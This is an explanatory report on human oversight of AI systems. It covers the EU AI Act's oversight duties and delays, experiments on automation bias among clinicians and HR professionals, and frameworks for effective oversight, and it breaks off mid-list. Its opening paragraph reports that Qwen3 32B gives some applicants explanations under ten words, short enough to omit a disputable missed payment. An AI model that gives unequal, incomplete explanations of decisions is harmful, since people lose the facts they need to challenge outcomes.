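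The most worrying examples came from Qwen3 32B, which sometimes explained a decision in fewer than ten words for one person and in several paragraphs for another. A letter that short could easily leave out the missed payment that an applicant might want to dispute. Instructing the model to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length. If those differences are mostly random, an instruction about fairness is unlikely to remove them, and a fixed list of points that every letter must cover would probably work better.

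## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in addition to providing the right to an explanation in Article 86. A company that develops an AI system therefore first has to determine whether the system is high-risk.

### How a court tool becomes high-risk

The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. HMRC's comparison of two sets of records would probably fall outside this definition, so a benefits office in an EU country could make the same comparison without having to follow the Act's oversight rules.

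Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. The Annex III entry for courts covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. The Commission thinks a system is covered even if it helps only with research and interpretation, or only with applying the law.

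A system's intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so how a particular judge uses the system does not change its classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses.

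A research tool sold to courts is high-risk if, for example, a judge enters the facts of a tenancy dispute and the tool picks ten earlier judgments and suggests how they apply. A database that the judge searches by keyword is generally not high-risk, because it does not analyse the facts of the case. The same research tool is also not high-risk if it is sold only to lawyers, because they do not act on the court's behalf, although their mistakes may reach the same judge.

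The European Commission gives further examples for courts on its AI Act website:

| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Groups similar cases, finds earlier ones and suggests text for the judgment | High-risk |
| Transcribes hearings | Not on the list |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialism | Not on the list |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not on the list |
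| Sorts incoming claims by area of law | On the list in principle, but exempt |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it has not addressed | Exempt |

Some of these distinctions are slight. A tool that only organises the evidence could easily affect the outcome if its chronology leaves out the tenant's first complaint about the mould.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it is only meant to do one of four things:

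- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished judgment
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

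Such a system is exempt because it is considered not to materially influence the decision. The Commission reads the conditions for this exemption narrowly. A tool that ranks documents or labels them "less useful" does more than a procedural task, and one that makes a recommendation on a specific case does more than preparatory work. Splitting a tool into modules does not secure the exemption either. A module that extracts facts from claims might be exempt by itself, but not as part of a system that also suggests text for the judgment. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm briefing, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

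A system that profiles people can never be exempt under Article 6(3). A risk score like Eric Loomis's evaluates how a person is likely to behave, so its provider could not claim the exemption. In other cases the provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt and, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), must register the system in an EU database if it claims the exemption.

### Adding a human reviewer

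Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, interprets the draft guidelines to mean that a provider cannot keep its system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve each output if that person cannot in fact overturn it. This suggests that a reviewer who can overturn outputs might affect the classification.

The draft's section on human involvement is stricter. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what a system is for, so adding one does not affect whether the system is on the Annex III list, whatever the reviewer's powers. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence for one of the exemptions, for example by showing that the system just refines work a person has finished. This rule is also easier to apply, because an authority does not have to find out how much power a reviewer has in practice. That may be much less than the reviewer has on paper,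 as it was for some of the Polish employment advisers.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that businesses had originally expected it by 2 February. The Commission extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but SRD found no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, including on oversight.

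### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the research tool, such misuse would include a judge copying the suggested reasoning without opening the judgments. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

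Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | In the tenancy case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | The judge knows that the tool lacks judgments from the past three months |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A notice warns that the top result may not be the most relevant |
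| Interpret the output correctly | The judge knows that "92% match" measures similar wording, not the strength of an argument |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The judge can reject all ten judgments and do the research by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The court can switch the tool off without losing its case files |

A judge already has the power to override a tool and needs no special feature to use it. Omissions are a harder problem, because a judge can reject a bad precedent on the screen but not notice a better one that the tool left out. The first of the five abilities, understanding the system's capacities and limitations, is therefore probably the most useful here, provided that the company knows what its tool tends to miss and tells the court. The duty on automation bias is modest, since an overseer can be aware of the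 bias and still give in to it.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

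The second person helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept only 4% when their errors are independent, but the figure could stay near 20% when a close resemblance misleads them both. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the double check disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems.

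### What the company and the court must do

Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions that the court can understand. They must cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the company measured it, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. For example, the company might report that in a test on 500 past tenancy cases, the tool found 85% of the judgments experts considered relevant, but only 60% in cases involving social housing. A judge would then know to search further in social housing cases.

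The instructions must also describe any technical means the tool has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not require the company to use SHAP, counterfactuals or any other particular method.

Article 26 sets out most of the court's duties as the deployer. The court must follow the tool's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the tool works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the company and the supervising authority. It must also tell the landlord and tenant, if they are individuals, that it uses the tool in deciding their case. They may be able to request an explanation under Article 86.

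The judge is the obvious overseer in each case, but sees only a small share of the tool's output. If the tool regularly misses judgments that favour tenants, somebody has to compare many cases to notice. The court would be wise to give this comparison to a second person, who could examine the logs without a say in individual judgments.

Before the court first uses the tool, Article 27 requires it to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe:

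- how the court will use the tool
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how the court will implement human oversight
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

A court that does the assessment carefully would probably identify tenants without lawyers as a group at risk, because nobody on their side is likely to find the judgment that the tool missed. The court must send the results to the supervising authority. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have to do this assessment.

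### Standards and the presumption of compliance

The articles leave many practical questions open, such as how prominently the tool must warn about missing judgments. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should answer some of them. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, but they can still show that the system breaks the law. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

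The standards are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. Both bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard was ready, and the others, including the one that will cover human oversight, were still in development.

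The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which means a provider's procedures for designing, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared. It took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission put it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

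EN 18286 also covers human oversight, but as something a provider must manage. The company that makes the research tool could have an excellent procedure for designing warnings and still produce warnings that judges ignore. The standard applies only to the provider, so a court that buys a tool from a certified company must still choose and train its own overseers.

### The postponement

The missing standards were one reason for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems, such as the research tool, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

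The official text shows that Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and that the Council's decision completed the adoption on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. Some sources give different adoption dates. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives 8 July, the date of signing. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June, since the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that Parliament voted in June.

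The case for the delay is mainly practical. Without standards or final guidelines, a provider would have had to guess what effective oversight requires and perhaps redesign its system later. Many of the national bodies meant to supervise and assess systems were not ready either. According to the regulation's preamble, these delays made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that companies had long sought guidance on high-risk systems. Even the draft guidelines came less than three months before the original deadline.

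The main argument against the delay is that people lose sixteen months of protection, and in some cases much more. Because the Act exempts older private systems until their design changes significantly, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in March 2027 may never have to comply. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

The practical case for delay is also weaker for some duties than for others. A company may reasonably want a technical standard before it designs an interface for judges, but a court can decide who will oversee the tool, give that person enough time, and warn the parties without one. The EU could have kept more of the deployers' duties on the original schedule, although deployers would have had to carry them out without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

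By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only given itself more time. The regulation does leave the main oversight duties in place, but it softens a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the training that Article 26 requires.

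### Does the Act require oversight that works?

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system effectively, but the Act does not specify how many errors they must catch. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that this approach depends on people overseeing algorithms well, but studies have found that they often do it poorly.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that a regulator can check procedure but not the overseer's ability. The court can produce a training certificate and a document naming the overseer, but neither shows whether the judge would notice a missing precedent. Bauer adds that this ability declines when the system is good. A judge who has found nothing wrong in 200 cases will probably check the next one less carefully, and may get out of practice at legal research.

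Bauer proposes a contract in which the provider promises to pay the client if the human safeguard fails. This promise costs less for a provider that actually maintains capable staff. The payment has to be large because the client cannot always prove the failure. If a failure costs €10,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the provider must promise €20,000 for the client to break even on average. Some courts may refuse to enforce a payment of twice the loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human skill as a reason to enforce one. The remedy also suits businesses better than courts, because the payment would go to the court that bought the tool, while the tenant who lost the case would still have to appeal.

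McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to provide a competent overseer or enforce the requirement. As an example of what can go wrong, McClune cites contractors whom OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The criticism about enforcement goes too far, since a large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The criticism is fairer when applied to courts, because each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, and the supervising authority may not interfere with judges' work on their cases.

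Defenders of the Act can reply that it does require some evidence. Article 9 requires the provider to test its system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The provider could, for instance, give 30 judges past cases from which it has removed an important precedent, and count how many notice. If only five did, the provider would struggle to argue that people can oversee the system effectively. The law could hardly set one pass mark for courts, banks and border posts, so it makes sense to leave the details to standards.

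This reply is convincing about the provider, but the provider chooses the test and the pass mark. For court tools, it also certifies its own compliance without an outside body. The court must monitor the tool and describe its oversight arrangements, but it has no equivalent duty to measure how many errors its judges catch. The 30 judges in the company's trial may have had an hour for each case, while a judge in a busy tenancy court may have ten minutes.

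## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Researchers have measured how many errors overseers other than judges catch. They show people a system's output on cases with a known answer, then compare the results with what the people or the system would have achieved alone. A useful experiment must count both the errors people fix and the correct outputs they wrongly change. The AI Act does not require courts to measure how many errors their judges catch.

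### How an overseer can add errors

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 benefit decisions wrong. An overseer reviews every decision, catches 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors and misses 20, but she also turns 95 of the 950 correct decisions into wrong ones. After her review, 115 decisions are wrong instead of 50, even though she caught most of the system's errors.

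She reduces the total only if she adds fewer errors than the 30 she fixes, so she must wrongly override less than about 3.2% of the correct outputs (30 of 950). In general, oversight reduces the number of errors if

w < c × e/(1 − e)

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and w is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. If the system produces 19 correct outputs for every error, she improves its accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Someone who overrides at random is equally likely to override either, so on average she makes this system less accurate.

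The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they may not be. Stopping an eligible family's benefit probably does more harm than paying an ineligible one for another month. If each error she fixes were five times as harmful as each one she adds, she could wrongly override almost 16% of the correct outputs before doing more harm than good.

### Knee scans and mammograms

In one of the more encouraging experiments, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 knee scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The researchers chose at random who would start with the AI. They also showed the clinicians examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low.

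The clinicians alone got 12.8% of the scans wrong, the AI alone got about 9% wrong, and clinicians with the AI got 3.6% wrong. Clinicians with the AI caught about two thirds of its errors and overrode fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. By the formula, they could have overridden almost 7% of its correct diagnoses and still been as accurate as the AI alone.

In 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a wrong diagnosis from the AI led a clinician to misdiagnose a scan they had diagnosed correctly on their own. These cases made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them, so a hospital probably can't detect automation bias by asking its staff.

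Clinicians with no training in sports medicine gained the most, improving from 79.0% to 95.5% accuracy. But the AI misled each of them about 4.5 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for the experts. The conditions were also unlike those in a real clinic. The clinicians looked for a single injury, never met a patient, and spent about nine seconds on each scan when they had the AI's help.

Dratsch and colleagues got a much worse result with mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when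 it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

If the higher figures apply to all the mammograms with correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would have got about 38% of the last 40 wrong, compared with 30% for the suggestions alone. Very experienced ones would have got about 29% wrong, barely better than the suggestions. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a trusted system can mislead people than of how often this happens in hospitals.

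### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

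People with AI did much better than people alone (0.64), but slightly worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. Participants identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

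The knee experiment is an exception to this pattern. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician, yet the two together were more accurate than either alone. The clinicians and the AI mostly made mistakes on different scans, and both were wrong in only about 2% of readings. An overseer who is less accurate overall can apparently still help if her mistakes differ from the system's and she can recognise some of the system's mistakes.

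The meta-analysis also averages over widely varying experiments. Some tested doctors, and others tested students or people doing small paid tasks online. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (effect size 0.19), although this could be due to chance.

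Newer work includes trials in real workplaces, such as *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection. Staff could see a risk score for some of the children referred to them but not for others. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Access to it reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. This is good evidence that a score can help staff, but it does not show how often they noticed when a score was wrong.

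### Overseers and discrimination

An early experiment suggested that overseers may use a system's advice differently depending on a defendant's race. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict defendants' behaviour before trial. Even with a risk tool's advice, the participants predicted less accurately than the tool alone. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) recounts that they were also more likely to predict a higher risk for black defendants when they had the tool's help. It also cites an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which race did not affect people's predictions of reoffending. Neither experiment tested judges, who have more experience and more information about each defendant.

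The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, and trained AI models to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and paid the professionals based on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

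About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest got recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same extent, but neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality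 bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their results only partly support this conclusion, because personal preferences influenced choices just as much without an AI as with either one.

The experiment also differs from a test of whether people notice errors, because a professional had to be willing to lose money to correct the generic AI's discrimination. Gender and nationality helped to predict performance in this group, and removing them lowered the models' accuracy by about seven percentage points. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. An overseer may recognise discrimination and still allow it,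 so an employer that wants her to stop it has to tell her so and accept the financial cost.

### Explanations can make errors more convincing

Experiments give only limited support to the common expectation that explanations help overseers separate good outputs from bad ones. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

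Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested AI explanations on clinicians diagnosing patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an ordinary AI model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine with them. Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations did not significantly help clinicians who used the biased model.

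Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong outputs, according to experiments that Green cites in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). An explanation gives people a reason to agree, and many will not check whether the reason is good. A loan officer who reads that an applicant was refused for a missed payment may find this plausible and not check whether the bank recorded the payment correctly.

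Accepting more of the system's outputs can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose explanations make the overseer in the benefits example accept more outputs, both right and wrong, so that she catches only 50% of the errors but wrongly overrides only 5% of the correct outputs. She now misses 25 errors instead of 20 but adds about 48 instead of 95, so the total falls from 115 to about 73. That is still more than the 50 errors the system makes alone, and five more people are left with errors she would have caught before.

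An agency that tests explanations should therefore report both rates, because overall accuracy could rise while the overseer becomes worse at the task the law assigns to her. With every recommendation, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a grade for each characteristic, including gender, so they could see where the generic AI's discrimination entered the calculation. The experiment can't show whether they would have behaved differently without these grades.

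### What helps overseers

Researchers have proposed many remedies for automation bias but tested fewer of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of published reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies without evaluating how well they work.

Training is the most common proposal for helping overseers catch errors. The clinicians in the knee experiment all had some training and did well overall, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The training also didn't stop the AI from misleading them most often on scans where its confidence was only 25%, even though the researchers had told them that such diagnoses were highly unreliable.

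**A confidence display** has the same weakness, because those clinicians saw the AI's confidence, with a warning colour, on every scan. In a simulation, the researchers found that withholding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have worked better. Misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77, and the AI would still have corrected 806 of the 833 mistakes it corrected in the experiment. Total mistakes would have fallen by less, from 290 to 265. The simulation used the same readings to choose the scans and to estimate the benefit, so the gain could well be smaller with new scans.

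**Time** matters because checking takes effort. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often work to a tight schedule with many cases to review (summarised by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025). *Check the box!*, an experiment on shortlisting job applicants with AI, found that how intensively people checked the AI's work affected the quality of their decisions. It concludes that employers need to consider both how the software is designed and how the work is organised. Extra time may not be enough if people don't use it for checking. The knee clinicians had no reason to hurry, yet those without sports medicine training cut their average reading time from 16 seconds to nine with the AI.

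Deciding before seeing the system's answer makes it harder to adopt that answer without thinking. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so these designs may be difficult to introduce in a busy office.

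A system can also use the person's first answer to decide whether to offer advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk of 50 defendants. After each prediction, a program estimated whether the risk tool would likely be more accurate than the participant, and showed the tool's score only if so. People made better predictions with this selective advice than when they saw the score every time. The participants were again online workers, so a court would need to repeat the test with judges.

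An employer could combine several of these measures. For example, before seeing the travel flag, an HMRC caseworker could record whether the payroll data suggest that a claimant is in the UK. If the flag then changed her mind, she would have to explain why, and an auditor could count how often such changes were wrong.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that staff keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. All of them assume that people can provide effective oversight, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

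If Green is right, the policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. They create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed or controversial tools on the grounds that a person will correct the mistakes. They also shift blame from the officials who bought the tool and the company that built it to frontline staff. Eric Loomis's case fits the first point, since the Wisconsin court allowed a secret score partly because judges could disregard it. HMRC could likewise point to the manual step before each Child Benefit suspension, although it had moved the payroll search that would have made this step useful.

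Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, warns in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI meant to assist doctors can impose "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on them. A doctor may be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

Green wants to replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects. The public could then review and reject the proposal. Few governments have gone this far. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government policy.

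Defenders of human oversight reply that it works under definable conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says these include errors that people can detect, overseers with the skill to detect them, and effective ways to intervene. The knee experiment supports this view, because clinicians working under these conditions caught most of the AI's errors and rarely added their own.

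This reply answers the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it barely addresses the complaint about policies, because most of the rules Green criticises don't require an agency to show that the conditions hold. Green and the defenders want much the same thing here, and differ mainly over what should happen when evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out until the agency has the evidence. That is safer for decisions about who goes to prison, but it has a drawback when unaided people make many mistakes. A hospital that refused to use the knee system until it had a perfect overseer would have kept an error rate of 12.8% when 3.6% was possible.

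Oversight also has purposes that an accuracy test doesn't cover, such as treating claimants with respect and making someone answerable for the decision. An overseer who approves decisions without examining them achieves neither, so an agency still needs to find out what its overseers do in practice.

### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

As a system improves, its overseer has fewer errors to catch and more opportunities to wrongly change a correct output. The table shows 10,000 cases with an overseer who catches 60% of the errors, however accurate the system is.

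| System's error rate | Errors she fixes | Correct outputs she can wrongly override before making things worse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 15% |
| 5% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.06% |

Even a careful person would struggle to keep wrong overrides below 0.06%. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that she still catches 60% of the errors when only one output in a thousand is wrong. AI has become much more capable since the experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, so the cases in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people made the results worse are probably more common now.

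Withholding the system's weaker predictions may not solve this. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated clinicians working with AI and found that withholding poor predictions helped when the clinician was more accurate than the system. When the system was more accurate, showing every prediction worked better, since even a low-confidence prediction may be better than the clinician's unaided judgment.

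It might help more to divide the work, with the system deciding routine cases and passing on those where a person is likely to do better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than either alone (0.22), but with so few results this could be chance. Article 22 of the GDPR also limits how far an agency can take this approach, because it restricts decisions that nobody reviews.

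An overseer has the best chance of improving on an accurate system when she has relevant information that the system lacks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the facts that the AI had used, so they had little to add. A caseworker who learns that a claimant was in hospital on the day of her supposed flight can correct the system even if it judges travel records far better than she does. The minority of American bail judges who outperformed an algorithm also seemed to use information that it lacked.

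Gaudeul and colleagues suggest exploring ways to base overrides on factors that only people can judge. For instance, an agency could require the overseer to name the fact that the system missed. In the original example of 1,000 cases, this rule might halve the number of errors she fixes, from 30 to 15, because she could no longer act on a hunch. But if it also cut her wrong overrides from 95 to 10, total errors would fall to 45, five fewer than the system would have made alone.

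## The 2025 Dagstuhl framework and tests of oversight

An agency that wants its overseers to do as well as the clinicians in the knee experiment has to know what they need and how to check that they have it. Twenty-nine people, mostly academics from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, met at Schloss Dagstuhl from 29 June to 4 July 2025 to work on this. The group behind the 2016 principles had also met there. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the 2025 participants hoped to establish "a science of human oversight". In one exercise, participants invented episodes for the television series *Black Mirror*, including one about a border guard whose job becomes a formality once AI takes over his decisions.

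Twenty of the participants published a framework in March 2026 (Gaube et al.). It defines human oversight as deliberate work in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it, to reduce the system's risks sufficiently. "Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the job and train the overseer, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake does not qualify. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

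The framework distinguishes three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally so that she and the system do better together than either would alone. The overseer who fixed 30 benefit decisions and spoiled 95 was fairly good at error detection, but she left claimants worse off. An agency that wants fewer errors than its system makes alone has to aim for synergy.

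### Two layers and a cycle

The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer consists of the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer consists of the job of overseeing the task layer, any software that helps with this, the overseers and the rules they work under. In the paper's hospital example, software marks possible bleeding on head scans and radiologists make the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. One person can have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who both uses the software and overrides it.

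Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks at many cases and changes the system or the way people use it, for example by retraining the model. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the law and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer orders retraining after reports from patients. HMRC's problem with the land border needed systemic oversight, because a caseworker looking at one claimant's file could hardly have noticed it.

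Every overseer goes through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose a radiologist notices that the software has missed a bleed. She judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the software and corrects the report. She also tells the safety officer, who starts another cycle by looking for similar cases. If the officer finds many, the head of the department may suspend the software for that type of patient. The overseers then keep monitoring to see whether their interventions worked.

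For monitoring to succeed, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. HMRC's temporary staff lacked the right information because they did not search the payroll records first. A judge who reads "92% match" as a measure of an argument's strength has the information but misinterprets it.

An overseer can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if an intervention that addresses the risk is feasible at that moment. Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked the authority. Feasibility can be harder to judge. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to bring a system to a halt in a safe state. Switching off recruitment software does not help an applicant whom the employer has already rejected, and the seminar's group on recruitment found it difficult to define a safe state for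 software that does not work in real time.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The framework draws on earlier work by some of the same researchers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives her no such power.
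- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored by watching a fleet of self-driving cars that her mind wanders, cannot do this reliably.
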